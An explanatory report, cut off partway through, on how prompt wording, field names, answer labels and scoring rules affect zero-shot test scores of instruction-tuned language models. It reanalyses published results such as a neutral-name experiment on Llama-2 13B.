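# How prompt wording and task labels distort zero-shot tests of instruction-tuned language models

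## What a zero-shot prompt contains and what its wording can change

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. People give it a task by writing a *prompt*, which is text that the model continues. Researchers measure the model's abilities by collecting many continuations and counting the correct ones. That count depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model, so one model can get quite different scores on two prompts that ask for the same thing.

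A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next piece of text, and it does not reliably follow instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked Google's 137-billion-parameter base model LaMDA-PT to translate "The dog runs" into French, and it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". To address this, they tried *instruction tuning*, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. They wrote ten *templates* for each of 62 existing datasets, a template being fixed text into which each item is inserted. They called the resulting model FLAN.

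Their test was *zero-shot*, meaning the prompt contained an instruction and the item to be answered but no solved examples (called *demonstrations*). They also kept whole families of tasks out of the tuning data. For example, the version of FLAN they tested on logical inference between sentences was not tuned on any inference datasets.

Wording still mattered a good deal. On the inference dataset SNLI, FLAN averaged 43.0% over nine templates, with a spread of 7.4 points around that mean; random guessing would score 33.3%. On IMDB film reviews, the average was 94.1% and the spread only 0.4 points. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* that when a zero-shot score is poor, it can be hard to tell whether the prompt or the model is at fault.

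### One test item, written out

Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task that turns up most often in work on this problem. A system reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, conflicts with it, or does neither. The usual names for these three relations are entailment, contradiction and neutral. SNLI, the Stanford collection that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built from photo captions, contains 570,152 such pairs. One of them pairs "A soccer game with multiple males playing." with "Some men are playing a sport." All five people who labelled it chose entailment. As a full zero-shot prompt, it might look like this:

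```
Read two sentences and decide how the second relates to the first.
Answer "entailment" if the second must be true whenever the first is true,
"contradiction" if it cannot be true when the first is true,
and "neutral" if it might or might not be true.
```

Premise: A soccer game with multiple males playing.
Hypothesis: Some men are playing a sport.

Options: entailment, neutral, contradiction
Answer:
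```

The two sentences about sport are the item, which stays the same however the test is built. The tester chooses everything else, and the wording can vary in four places.

The opening lines are the *task definition*, which states what the model must do and what each answer means. Wang, Mishra and colleagues asked reviewers for *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a collection of 1,616 tasks, to check that each definition would let an average speaker of the language solve the task. Their definitions average 56.6 words, and by their count FLAN's average 8.2. Some tests have no definition. The SNLI template in *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) consists of the two sentences under "Premise" and "Hypothesis", the three relations as options A, B and C, and the word "Answer".

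A definition can also settle things that the names leave open. Take a pair that Bowman and colleagues discuss: a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean, a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean. If both sentences describe one event they contradict each other, and if not the pair is neutral. Knowing the word "contradiction" does not help here. (The definition in the prompt above does not help either; a careful one would say that both sentences describe the same scene.)

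"Premise" and "Hypothesis" are *field names*, the words that introduce the parts of the input. They mainly show which sentence is supposed to entail the other. The order matters because a football match entails a sport, but not the reverse. An appendix to the FLAN paper writes one item in three styles, and the version in the style of T5, an older Google model, swaps the two names relative to the FLAN version. The swap looks like a slip, but a reader who relied on the names would be answering a different question.

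The next part of the prompt is the *answer labels*, the words or symbols that the model must output for each class. Researchers often call the mapping from class to word a *verbalizer*. The same three relations can appear as "entailment, neutral, contradiction", as the letters A, B and C, or as "true, false, or neither". The last set is the appendix's wording in the style of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

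The fourth place where wording matters is the *scoring rule*, which is outside the prompt. It marks the model's output right or wrong by looking for particular words.

### How testers turn an output into a score

Testers usually evaluate base models by comparing probabilities. Instead of having the model write an answer, the tester measures how probable the model makes each permitted answer as the next text and counts the most probable one as its choice. Madaan and colleagues did this with the option letters. Wei and colleagues point out a problem with this method, which is that a model can spread its probability over many ways of giving the same answer. Suppose it puts 30% on "yes", 20% on phrases such as "it does", and 35% on "no". The tester would record "no" even though half the probability is on affirmative answers. FLAN's templates therefore end with a list of the permitted options.

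Under exact matching, the model writes freely, and its output is correct only if it equals the expected answer. This is by far the most common scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching and 40.7% used nothing else.

Similarity matching is less strict. One version, BERTScore Accuracy, uses the word representations inside a smaller language model to find the permitted option closest in meaning to the output, and counts that option as the answer. Some testers instead ask a second language model to judge whether the output is correct. Bean and colleagues found such judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks. They advise testers to validate any model that extracts answers from free text, since it can introduce its own biases.

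### How a score can measure the wrong thing

A model's skill at inference cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows the social science term *constructs* for such quantities, which researchers can measure only through imperfect indicators such as test scores. A *confound* is anything other than the target skill that changes the score, so the score alone does not show whether the skill or the confound produced it. Bean and colleagues give examples close to this report's subject, including a required output format that is itself hard to produce and complicated instructions that hurt weaker models more than stronger ones.

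In the football prompt the confound is familiarity with words like "premise" and "entailment". A little invented arithmetic shows how it gets into the number. Say a model grasps what the prompt wants on a share *r* of the items. On those it answers correctly at a rate *s*, which is its real skill at inference. On the rest it guesses and is right at a rate *g*, one third for three options. Then

score = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *g*

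With *s* at 90%, a model that always identifies the task scores 90%. If neutral names cut *r* to one half, the score drops to about 62%, although the model infers as well as before. The ranking of models can also reverse. A model with 90% skill that identifies the task on 60% of items scores about 67%, while a model with 75% skill that recognises the usual names every time scores 75%.

Real models seem to behave as if *r* and *s* were separate. Madaan and colleagues tested base models from the Llama and Mistral families on five inference datasets. Zero-shot accuracy was poor on four of them, and a single demonstration raised it sharply. One example is unlikely to teach a model to draw inferences, but it can show what the task is and what an answer looks like. The exception was a dataset whose answer options are full sentences, so the model had no class names to interpret. The study's prompts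 contained the customary names "Premise" and "Entailment", so those names alone were not enough for these base models.

### Five reasons why a score may fall when the names become neutral

To find out how much a score depends on such words, researchers replace them. A *semantic name* has an ordinary meaning that hints at the task, while a *neutral name* gives no hint. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, for example, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) changed "Premise" and "Hypothesis" to "Input 1" and "Input 2", and others have used strings like "foo" for answer labels. The *name effect* is the score with semantic names minus the score with neutral names, all else held equal. A positive name effect may mean that the model never understood the task, but at least five different things can produce the lower score with neutral names, and several can act at once.

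The original names may have given the model information that the new prompt lacks. Replacing every name in the template of Madaan and colleagues leaves only two sentences, three meaningless options and the word "Answer", and a person could not do the task from that either. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues tuned a version of FLAN on inputs and outputs without instructions, they still had to include instructions when testing it, because otherwise the model could not have known which task to perform.

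If lost information causes the name effect, the effect should be large where the prompt has no definition and vanish where a complete one remains. People given the neutral prompt should fail along with the model. People do not need the names when they have the explanation. Bowman and colleagues asked about 2,500 crowd workers to write captions that were "definitely" true of a photo, that might be true, or that were definitely false, and the instructions did not contain the words "premise", "hypothesis" or "entailment".

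Even when the neutral prompt explains everything, familiar names may let a model recognise a task it has seen many times instead of working from the explanation. Bigoulaeva and colleagues favour this interpretation. They think semantic labels give models an efficient way to draw on patterns in their training text.

An experiment with FLAN lends some support to the idea that a prompt can work by helping a model recognize the task. Wei and colleagues tuned another version on inputs that carried a tag naming the task and dataset instead of an instruction. On inference datasets, which were absent from its tuning, this model scored 60.2% with the tag alone, against 56.2% for ordinary FLAN with full instructions. That lead is shaky because it came largely from one dataset with 56 validation items, and across four task families the tagged model did worse (an average of 47.0 against 55.2). Still,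 a tag explains very little, so any help it gave on inference probably came from the model recognizing the task.

On this account, the name effect should persist even when the prompt fully defines the task, whereas a complete definition should remove an effect caused by lost information. The name effect should be largest for tasks with familiar names, especially NLI, and close to zero for newly invented tasks. Misleading names should do more harm than neutral ones because they point to some other familiar task.

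**Initial probabilities of the answer words.** A model assigns some answer words a higher probability than others even before it is given the item. "Neutral" and "contradiction" occur at different rates in ordinary text, as do "yes" and "no", so changing the labels changes these initial probabilities.

This predicts that the model will choose one label too often, whatever the item. The errors should change when the tester assigns the same label words to different classes, but not when only the field names change. Semantic labels won't necessarily give higher scores than neutral ones. If "entailment" is an improbable word for some model, replacing it with a neutral label could raise that model's score.

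**An unfamiliar layout.** A prompt with neutral names may be hard for a tuned model only because its layout differs from the instructions the model was tuned on, not because of its meaning. Wei and colleagues tested their tagged model with the tags it knew from tuning and with natural instructions it had never seen. On inference, it scored 60.2% with the tags and 52.8% with the natural instructions. On answering questions from memory, it scored 40.8% with the tags and 44.8% with the natural instructions. Over four task families, the two formats came out level. Matching the tuning layout can therefore add several points, but it does not always help.

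If layout causes the drop in accuracy, changes that keep every name intact, such as moving the options above the sentences, should lower accuracy about as much as renaming does. Tuning on neutral layouts should close the gap. A base model has not been tuned on any layout, so its accuracy should fall less than its tuned counterpart's, provided that the tester first uses demonstrations to raise it above chance.

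**Missed answers.** The model may answer correctly in a form that the scoring rule does not count as correct. For example, if "foo" is the label for cases where the second sentence follows from the first, the model could write that the second sentence follows from the first instead of writing "foo".

Scoring can also fail with ordinary labels. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned a copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that sometimes printed every option with a tick or a cross beside it, and BERTScore Accuracy could not identify the chosen option. On a school maths problem, its output began with the correct answer, 48, and continued with nonsensical sums; its exact-match score on that benchmark was 1.9%. On SNLI, a three-way task, it scored 25.4%, which is below chance, while a second copy, tuned to write out examples before answering, reached 88.8%. Scoring errors may not explain the whole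 gap, but a below-chance score is a good reason to read the outputs.

If the name effect arises because the scorer misses correct answers, reading the raw outputs or rescoring them under a more lenient rule should recover the lost points. A test that compares the probabilities of the answer options should not lose points this way, because the model writes no text for a scorer to misread. In such a test, though, the model's preference for certain answer words affects the score directly.

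## How unified prompt formats are built

Replacing the names in a prompt with neutral ones can also remove other information, and how much depends on how the tester builds the neutral version. The term "unified format" has two meanings in the literature. It usually means a common way of writing many datasets as text, with names the designers choose. Some researchers use it for a layout with neutral names such as "Input 1" and "Input 2". A format that is unified only in the first sense can contain many hints about the task.

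The pair "A man plays a guitar" and "A man plays an instrument" is enough to compare the formats. The first sentence entails the second, but not the other way around, since the man might be playing a piano.

### A common layout for many datasets

Older models such as Google's BERT produced one class for each input or each word. They could sort reviews into positive and negative, but they could not write a translation. Raffel and colleagues (2019) wanted a single method for both kinds of task. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, they turned every task into text that goes in and text that comes out, and they called their model T5. A short prefix identifies the task. To translate "That is good.", T5 receives "translate English to German: That is good." The guitar pair would look like this:

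```
mnli premise: A man plays a guitar. hypothesis: A man plays an instrument.
```

T5 should then output the word "entailment". The prefix "mnli" is the name of a dataset, a successor to SNLI with more varied text. The prompt does not define the task, and a person who had never heard of MNLI would learn nothing from the prefix. T5 did not need a definition because Raffel and colleagues tuned it on many solved examples of each task. They found that changing the exact wording of the prefix "had limited impact" and did not look much further. That makes sense for a model already trained on the task, since the prefix only has to differ from the other prefixes, but the finding is a poor guide to zero-shot tests.

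T5's fields were not consistent either. The paper's main text puts the premise first, but an MNLI example in the appendix puts the hypothesis first. For RTE, an older inference dataset, the fields are named "sentence1" and "sentence2", which are about as neutral as "Input 1" and "Input 2". Raffel and colleagues probably kept the datasets' own column names.

Putting everything into text also changed some of the tasks. In one dataset, the model must rate the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. Raffel and colleagues rounded each rating to the nearest 0.2 and wrote it as text, so 2.57 became "2.6". This turned a numerical prediction into a choice among 21 strings.

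A dataset's name is no help to a model that has never seen the dataset, so Wei and colleagues wrote FLAN's prompts as instructions in ordinary English. They sorted their datasets into 12 clusters, such as inference, translation and sentiment analysis. Up to three of the ten templates for each dataset turn the task around, for example by requesting a film review instead of a verdict on one. During tuning, each example went into a randomly chosen template. The word OPTIONS introduces the list of permitted answers, so a sentiment item looks roughly like this:

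```
The plot was thin and the jokes were old.
Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?
OPTIONS: positive, negative
```

FLAN therefore has no fixed layout. Its prompts are alike only in containing a plain instruction and, for classification, a list of answers.

T0, a model that Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) built from a version of T5, has more wordings still. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the heading "A Unified Prompt Format" introduces a collection of 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. What the prompts have in common is a small templating language, which lets a program fill the slots in each template from the dataset. One template, for inference, is:

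```
If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?
```

A companion template turns the recorded class into "yes", "maybe" or "no". Thirty-six people from 24 institutions contributed prompts. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should understand them. Sanh and colleagues also removed prompts that required counting or numerical positions, so when the answer is in a passage, the model copies the words instead of giving their location.

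"Premise" and "Hypothesis" are slot names in this template, and only the program uses them. Once the guitar pair is in the slots, the model receives a question about whether one sentence is true if the other is. The question has no field names to replace, and its grammar shows which sentence to assume is true.

Sanh and colleagues wanted varied prompts partly because they believed that methods relying on a single prompt usually do not carry over to new wordings, or to tasks that don't fit the prompt's layout. Khashabi and colleagues, for example, had earlier put 20 question-answering datasets into one layout, with the question first, then lettered options, then the context.

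UniMC's developers accepted that risk. In *Zero-Shot Learners for Natural Language Understanding via a Unified Multiple Choice Perspective* (2022), they turned every task into multiple choice. The options come first, then a question if there is one, then the passage. A blank stands before each option, the model predicts "yes" or "no" for each blank, and the option with the strongest "yes" is the answer. The guitar pair becomes:

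```
[blank] We can infer that a man plays an instrument.
[blank] We can not infer that a man plays an instrument.
[blank] It is difficult for us to infer that a man plays an instrument.
Base on the paragraph.
A man plays a guitar.
```

("Base on" is the original wording.) The prompt contains neither field names nor the word "entailment", but "we can infer that" works as a very short task definition, though not a very good one. The middle option presumably stands for contradiction. But if the second sentence were "A man plays a guitar for money", we could not infer it from the passage, and it would also be difficult to infer, so a careful reader could defend two of the three answers.

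UniMC scored 60.9% on SNLI, against 43.0% for FLAN, which is almost 600 times larger. The layout alone does not explain this gap, because UniMC had earlier training on 14 multiple-choice datasets in the same layout. Without that training, it scored 38.1% on inference, where guessing would give 38.3%.

The question line did not always help. On DBpedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries by topic, UniMC scored 60.1% with the question "What is the topic of the articles?" and 88.9% without it. The developers suggest that datasets of written rather than spoken text may not need a question. But that explanation looks weak, because AG News is also written text and its scores were nearly the same either way (81.2% and 81.3%).

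### Formats with neutral names

Bigoulaeva and colleagues use "unified" for prompts with neutral names. Scores tended to be lower with these prompts, though not on every task. They applied the procedure to 19 tasks, ranging from translation to school maths, but their only example of it is the renaming of "Premise" and "Hypothesis", and the paper does not print the neutral templates. The code repository's README describes prompts that follow FLAN's original templates and prompts called SampleGen, in which the model writes examples before it answers, but it does not mention neutral prompts. Unless the templates are in the code files, anyone repeating the test will have to reconstruct them.

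For some of the 19 tasks, such a reconstruction would be guesswork. One of the paper's ordinary prompts for a task about filling a gap with the right noun consists of an instruction to continue the story, a sentence with a gap and the two candidate nouns. It has no field names for "Input 1" to replace.

### Converting a prompt step by step

To turn an ordinary prompt into a neutral one, a tester must list the fields, fix their order, give them neutral names, decide whether to keep the task definition, choose the answer labels, and fix the *output marker*, the word after which the model writes its answer. The table shows these six decisions for four kinds of task, with translation as the example of text generation.

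| | Inference | Question answering | Pronoun resolution | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields, in order | sentence to assume, sentence to judge | passage, question, options | sentence, pronoun, candidate noun | source sentence |
| Neutral names | Input 1, Input 2 | Input 1, Input 2, Input 3 | Input 1, Input 2, Input 3 | Input 1 |
| Definition, if it stays | Say whether Input 2 must, cannot or might be true, given Input 1. | Answer Input 2 from Input 1. Choose from Input 3. | Say whether Input 2, as used in Input 1, stands for Input 3. | Write Input 1 in German. |
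| Answer labels | A, B, C | the text of the options | A, B | none |
| Output marker | Output: | Output: | Output: | Output: |
| Clear without the definition? | no | mostly | no | no |

Without a task definition, the guitar pair would read "Input 1: A man plays a guitar. Input 2: A man plays an instrument. Output:". Even a model that guessed the task was inference would not know which sentence was the premise. The correct answer is entailment if the first sentence is the premise and neutral if the second is. The model could assume that the premise comes first, as is customary, but it would then be relying on familiarity with inference datasets, which the neutral names were meant to take out of the test.

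Reading the pairs backwards would affect some classes more than others. Contradiction holds in either order. Entailment usually becomes neutral, unless the sentences mean the same thing, and neutral can become entailment, as with "A man plays a guitar" and "A man plays a guitar for money". On a test with equal numbers of each class, a model that made perfect inferences but read every pair backwards would get the contradictions right but lose nearly all the entailment items and some of the neutral ones, so it would score at most slightly above two thirds. A model that does well on contradictions and badly on entailment may therefore be reading the pairs in the wrong order rather than failing at inference.

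People also mix up the direction of inference, even when the premise and hypothesis are named. *Concrete Subspace Learning based Interference Elimination for Multi-task Model Fusion* (2023), a paper about merging models, prints an MNLI example with the premise and hypothesis swapped but keeps the answer recorded for the original order. The mistake is visible only because the paper also prints the original fields with their names. The instructions for *WANLI* (2022), another inference dataset, contain a similar slip, describing a neutral hypothesis as "not entailed by the hypothesis". Readers who know the terms can easily correct that, but they might have more trouble with a prompt that confuses Input 1 with Input 2.

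A definition that uses the neutral names and plain words removes the ambiguity:

```
Decide how Input 2 relates to Input 1.
Answer "A" if Input 2 must be true whenever Input 1 is true,
"B" if Input 2 cannot be true when Input 1 is true,
and "C" if Input 2 might or might not be true.
```

Input 1: A man plays a guitar.
Input 2: A man plays an instrument.
Output:
```

Some published instructions would stop making sense if their inputs and labels were renamed. The MNLI prompt in *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) directs the model to classify the relationship between a premise and a hypothesis as Entailment, Neutral or Contradiction. After renaming, the model would have to classify the relationship between Input 1 and Input 2 as A, B or C, which nobody could do. The inference prompt in *SHALA-LLM* (2026) would still make sense with new names because it explains each label, for example that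 entailment means the hypothesis logically follows from the premise. The measured effect of renaming would therefore include a large loss of information for the *Easier to Judge than to Find* prompt but very little for the *SHALA-LLM* prompt.

A tester could also easily overlook a label name in the *SHALA-LLM* prompt. The label words appear in the list of options, in the explanations, and as keys in the fixed JSON structure in which the model must return a probability for each label. A tester who replaced them everywhere except in the keys would leave "entailment" in the prompt.

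Replacing field names like "Passage" with generic ones like "Input 1" does much less harm in question answering, because the question itself contains the request. In one of UniMC's training items, Jesse has picked up some sheet music and started to sing. The question is what Jesse will want to do next, and the options are to paint a picture, make a speech or start the song. A person could still answer if the parts were labeled "Input 1", "Input 2" and "Input 3". Without a name like "Passage" or "Context", though, it is a little less clear that the answer should come from the text and not from general knowledge. If there are no options, it may also be unclear whether to copy words from the text, which could decide whether an answer counts under exact matching.

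**Pronoun resolution.** The effect of neutral field names depends on the prompt the tester starts from. One item in *Ask Me Anything* (2022) gives the passage "Tom gave Ralph a lift to school so 'he' wouldn't have to walk", then asks whether "he" refers to Ralph. Changing "Passage" and "Question" to "Input 1" and "Input 2" makes little difference, since the question spells out the task. But a tester who started from the dataset's raw fields could write the sentence as Input 1, "he" as Input 2 and "Ralph" as Input 3, with A and B as answers. The model would then have to work out the task itself. Both prompts have neutral field names, so readers could not tell which one was used if a paper reported only "we used neutral names".

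Other layouts have fewer names to remove. For T5, Raffel and colleagues put asterisks around the pronoun and trained the model to output the noun it refers to. They had to drop about half the training examples from one dataset because the suggested noun was wrong and the right one was not recorded. UniMC's version of a similar task stops the text just before the crucial noun and offers two endings, such as "story was short" and "class was short". This is ordinary text continuation, with no names or instruction. It would make a useful control, because if adding "Input 1" before the text and "Output" after it lowered the score, lost names could not be the reason.

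Text generation tasks have no answer labels, but they do need a task definition. Without one, "Input 1: That is good. Output:" could be a request for a translation, a paraphrase, a reply or a sentiment judgment. The definition cannot be wholly neutral, because a translation prompt, for example, has to name the target language, such as German. The output marker may also be the entire instruction. Raffel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a language model received a document followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", and continued with a summary. If "Output:" replaced that marker, nothing in the prompt would indicate that a summary was wanted.

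### Names in standard benchmark prompts

Prompt formats normally use meaningful names, and not only for the fields. MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, normally comes with a header that names the school or university subject before the first question. This is a weaker hint than "Premise", since an exam question already makes clear what to do and often reveals its subject. The header might still help with words that have a special meaning in one subject, such as "normal" in statistics or "consideration" in contract law. A version of MMLU with neutral names would have to leave the subject out of the header as well as rename the parts of each question.

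A system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's text, can also name the task. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment on inference that changes only one sentence of the instruction and keeps the fields, labels and output format fixed, which is a good way to isolate that sentence's effect. However, the fixed system prompt describes the model as "a careful natural language inference classifier", so the task's name appears in every condition. That does no harm in a study of instructions, but in a study of task names it would restore the hint that the tester had removed from the fields.

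## Tests that replace the names of the input fields

Bigoulaeva and colleagues mainly studied whether instruction tuning gives a model new abilities or only makes the abilities of its base model easier to use. They argue for the second. In their view, a base model solves tasks by extrapolating from its *pretraining data*, the text from which it learned to predict the next piece, and a tuned model has the same limits. Near the end of the study, as one of several checks on this conclusion, they changed the field names "Premise" and "Hypothesis" to "Input 1" and "Input 2".

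### Comparing base and tuned models

A base model can rarely do a complex task from an instruction alone, so the comparison had to give it demonstrations. The study has five settings:

- the base model without demonstrations, as a control
- the base model with demonstrations from the task's own training data ("gold" demonstrations)
- a tuned model trained on prompts in the style of FLAN, tested zero-shot
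- SampleGen, a tuned model that writes two solved examples of its own and then answers
- the base model with the examples that SampleGen wrote as its demonstrations

The last setting is needed because SampleGen's answer may be unrelated to the examples it writes. If those examples also help the base model, they must illustrate the task reasonably well.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B, each on 20,000 prompts from 37 of FLAN's 62 datasets, and repeated the tuning of the 13B model with three random seeds. They tested the models on 21 tasks. They scored multiple-choice tasks with BERTScore Accuracy, except for the maths benchmark GSM8K, which required an exact match. They scored free-text tasks with F1, ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how many words or phrases the output shares with a reference answer.

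On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations where guessing scores 33%, the 13B base model got 36.9% without demonstrations and 63.7% with gold ones. The FLAN-style model got 61.1% and SampleGen 62.2%. On a puzzle about who holds which of seven objects after a series of swaps, every setting scored between 13% and 15%, which is what guessing gives. On the inference dataset SNLI, by contrast, the base model with demonstrations reached only 37.0%, against 80.7% for the FLAN-style model and 87.3% for SampleGen. But the tuned models had trained on SNLI, which gave them much more to learn from than a few demonstrations. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore compare how the settings rank the tasks, and report significant correlations.

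The ranking mixes accuracy with BLEU and ROUGE, which could produce a correlation by itself, because BLEU scores are low for almost any model. A recalculation from the published averages suggests that this mix doesn't fully explain the correlation. The rank correlation between the FLAN-style model and the base model with gold demonstrations is about 0.68 over all 21 tasks, where 1 would mean the same order, and about 0.67 over only the 15 accuracy tasks, counted in points above chance. So tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The pretraining data may be the reason, but the two models also share their size and architecture.

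The tuning data also appeared to matter. Bigoulaeva and colleagues separately tuned copies of the 13B model on different mixtures of tasks and tested them on MNLI. A copy tuned only on text generation tasks scored 37.6%, barely above chance. Adding language understanding tasks other than inference raised the score to 51.2%, adding one inference dataset as well raised it to 56.5%, and using MNLI itself as that dataset raised it to 64.8%. They note that the trend is not statistically significant because there were so few target tasks. It is still a reason for caution with the neutral-name test, because a tuned model could have learned to favor names such as "Premise" during tuning.

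### The neutral-name test

Bigoulaeva and colleagues reasoned that if a tuned model generalises better than a base model, it should score higher on prompts with neutral names. They report that both kinds of model did worse with neutral names, and they take this as a further sign that models extrapolate from pretraining data.

The test covers Llama-2 13B with one seed and 19 tasks (the earlier 21 without the two MNLI test sets). The table gives the published scores for SampleGen and for the base model with gold demonstrations. A positive name effect means the ordinary names helped.

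| Task | Chance | SampleGen, ordinary | SampleGen, neutral | Name effect | Base, ordinary | Base, neutral | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy* | | | | | | | |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50 | 66.04 | 59.72 | +6.3 | 50.72 | 50.12 | +0.6 |
| SNLI (inference) | 33 | 87.64 | 86.08 | +1.6 | 37.44 | 42.60 | −5.2 |
| StoryCloze (choose a story's ending) | 50 | 76.32 | 88.62 | −12.3 | 81.29 | 61.41 | +19.9 |
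| CoPA (choose a cause or effect) | 50 | 45.00 | 43.20 | +1.8 | 37.40 | 40.80 | −3.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no question on a passage) | 50 | 77.36 | 75.44 | +1.9 | 65.16 | 57.88 | +7.3 |
| Winogrande (fill a gap with a noun) | 50 | 67.88 | 64.33 | +3.6 | 53.75 | 50.28 | +3.5 |
| WSC273 (pronouns) | 50 | 62.64 | 60.07 | +2.6 | 56.41 | 56.41 | 0.0 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 65.37 | 64.34 | +1.0 | 62.98 | 53.94 | +9.0 |
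| Logical deduction (order of objects) | 20 | 22.25 | 26.50 | −4.3 | 28.42 | 23.58 | +4.8 |
| Strange Stories (why people act as they do) | 50 | 47.86 | 43.57 | +4.3 | 48.57 | 51.43 | −2.9 |
| Tracking seven objects | 14 | 15.21 | 13.93 | +1.3 | 13.86 | 12.21 | +1.7 |
| Causal judgement (did one event cause another?) | 50 | 49.34 | 46.05 | +3.3 | 49.34 | 53.95 | −4.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 25 | 49.44 | 54.97 | −5.5 | 57.85 | 45.82 | +12.0 |
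| *Overlap with a reference text* | | | | | | | |
| SQuAD (find an answer in a passage) | | 43.12 | 54.31 | −11.2 | 78.12 | 81.53 | −3.4 |
| DART (turn data into sentences) | | 15.71 | 51.59 | −35.9 | 62.50 | 61.39 | +1.1 |
| CommonGen (write a sentence from given words) | | 42.42 | 43.26 | −0.8 | 41.45 | 40.96 | +0.5 |
| English–German translation | | 33.63 | 33.49 | +0.1 | 12.73 | 16.35 | −3.6 |
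| English–Romanian translation | | 27.54 | 31.08 | −3.5 | 19.02 | 12.20 | +6.8 |
| Gigaword (write a headline) | | 11.94 | 16.15 | −4.2 | 31.49 | 18.43 | +13.1 |

For SampleGen, ordinary names score higher on 11 tasks and neutral names on 8. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 65% of the time. The median name effect is 1.0 point in favour of ordinary names, but the mean is 2.6 points in favour of neutral ones. Neither average is very reliable, because both combine percentages of correct answers with BLEU and ROUGE scores. DART also accounts for most of the mean, which falls to 0.8 points in favour of neutral names without it.

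The base model's results fit the published interpretation better. Ordinary names win on 12 tasks and neutral names on 6, with one tie, and the mean name effect is 3.0 points (median 1.1). Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 24% of the time, but some of the losses are large. Neutral names lower the base model's scores by 7 to 20 points on StoryCloze, Gigaword, GSM8K, SocialIQA, BoolQ and Romanian translation. Its three runs with ordinary names differ by less than 2 points on each of these tasks, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the losses. The 5-point gain on SNLI is just as far outside that variation, so changing the names can also help.

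StoryCloze gave the oddest result. Neutral names lowered the base model's score from 81% to 61% but raised SampleGen's from 76% to 89%. The test has 1,871 items, so a few lucky answers can't explain either change. Neutral names therefore don't hurt both kinds of model on every test.

Taken literally, Bigoulaeva and colleagues' prediction held. SampleGen outscored the base model on 14 of the 19 tasks with neutral names and on 11 with ordinary names. This isn't evidence of better generalisation, because SampleGen had been tuned on related tasks, the same reason the researchers gave for not comparing raw scores. A fairer test would be whether the name effect is smaller for the tuned model, but one seed of an unusual tuned model can't settle that.

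SampleGen is unusual because it writes examples before it answers. The FLAN-style model is much closer to the instruction-tuned models that people use, but the published results have no neutral column for it. The claim about tuned models therefore depends on SampleGen alone.

### How much of the SampleGen result is noise

Four tasks provide little evidence about the effect of names because the model could not do them under either wording. SampleGen scored below chance under both wordings on CoPA, Strange Stories and causal judgement, and about at chance on the tracking puzzle. All four count as wins for ordinary names. Without them, ordinary names win on 7 tasks and neutral names on 8.

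Small test sets add to the problem. The scores on Strange Stories, 47.86% and 43.57%, correspond to 67 and 61 correct answers out of 140, so names appear to add six correct answers. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores of this kind is about 6 points, larger than the 4.3-point gap.

Scores also vary with tuning. SampleGen's three runs with ordinary names scored 43.1, 59.4 and 62.8 on SQuAD. Its score with neutral names, 54.3, is well above the first run, which is the one used in the neutral-name comparison, but below the other two. On DART, all three runs with ordinary names scored between 12 and 20, far below the 51.6 with neutral names. However, the smaller 7B version of SampleGen scored 52.5 on DART with ordinary names, so the 13B model seems to have had some trouble with the ordinary DART prompts that neutral wording happened to avoid. The trouble was probably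 not just in how the scorer read the final answer, since the base model also did badly with the DART examples that SampleGen wrote (12.4, against 39.5 in the neutral version).

Bigoulaeva and colleagues don't say whether they tuned a separate SampleGen on neutral prompts or gave neutral prompts to the one they already had. In the caption of the results table, they call the neutral results "evaluation setups" but also refer to "unified models", which could mean either. Two details hint at separate tuning. In their code documentation, they write that they tuned on many prompt variations and had to create separate datasets for each. In the published SampleGen prompt for Winogrande, names like "Context 1" and "Options 1" appear only in the text the model learns to write, and changing those would normally mean tuning the model again.

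If the neutral SampleGen was tuned separately, it differs from the ordinary one in its training run as well as its field names, so it makes sense to compare it with all three ordinary runs. Its score lies inside their range on 8 tasks, above it on 5 and below it on 6. A fourth run with the *same* names would fall outside the range of the first three about half the time, or on 9 or 10 of the 19 tasks, and the neutral version did so on 11. Apart from DART and perhaps StoryCloze, SampleGen's results look much like those from tuning the same model once more.

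The results would be more surprising if the model was not tuned separately for this layout, because a model tuned on ordinary prompts would then have gained 12 points on StoryCloze and 36 on DART from a layout it had never seen.

### Convoluted wording and Scottish Gaelic

Two further checks used SocialIQA, where the ordinary prompt labels its fields "Question" and "Options". Bigoulaeva and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite this short frame in six increasingly convoluted steps. The first version opens with "Consider the following inquiry", and the sixth with "the subsequent conundrum is hereby articulated". The meaning stays roughly the same, so this tests unfamiliar wording without removing information.

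| Prompt | FLAN-style | SampleGen | Base with gold demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.13 | 62.18 | 63.71 |
| Level 1 | 62.21 | 51.01 | 52.33 |
| Level 2 | 61.18 | 46.43 | 52.06 |
| Level 4 | 59.61 | 47.14 | 48.10 |
| Level 6 | 52.75 | 40.03 | 48.00 |

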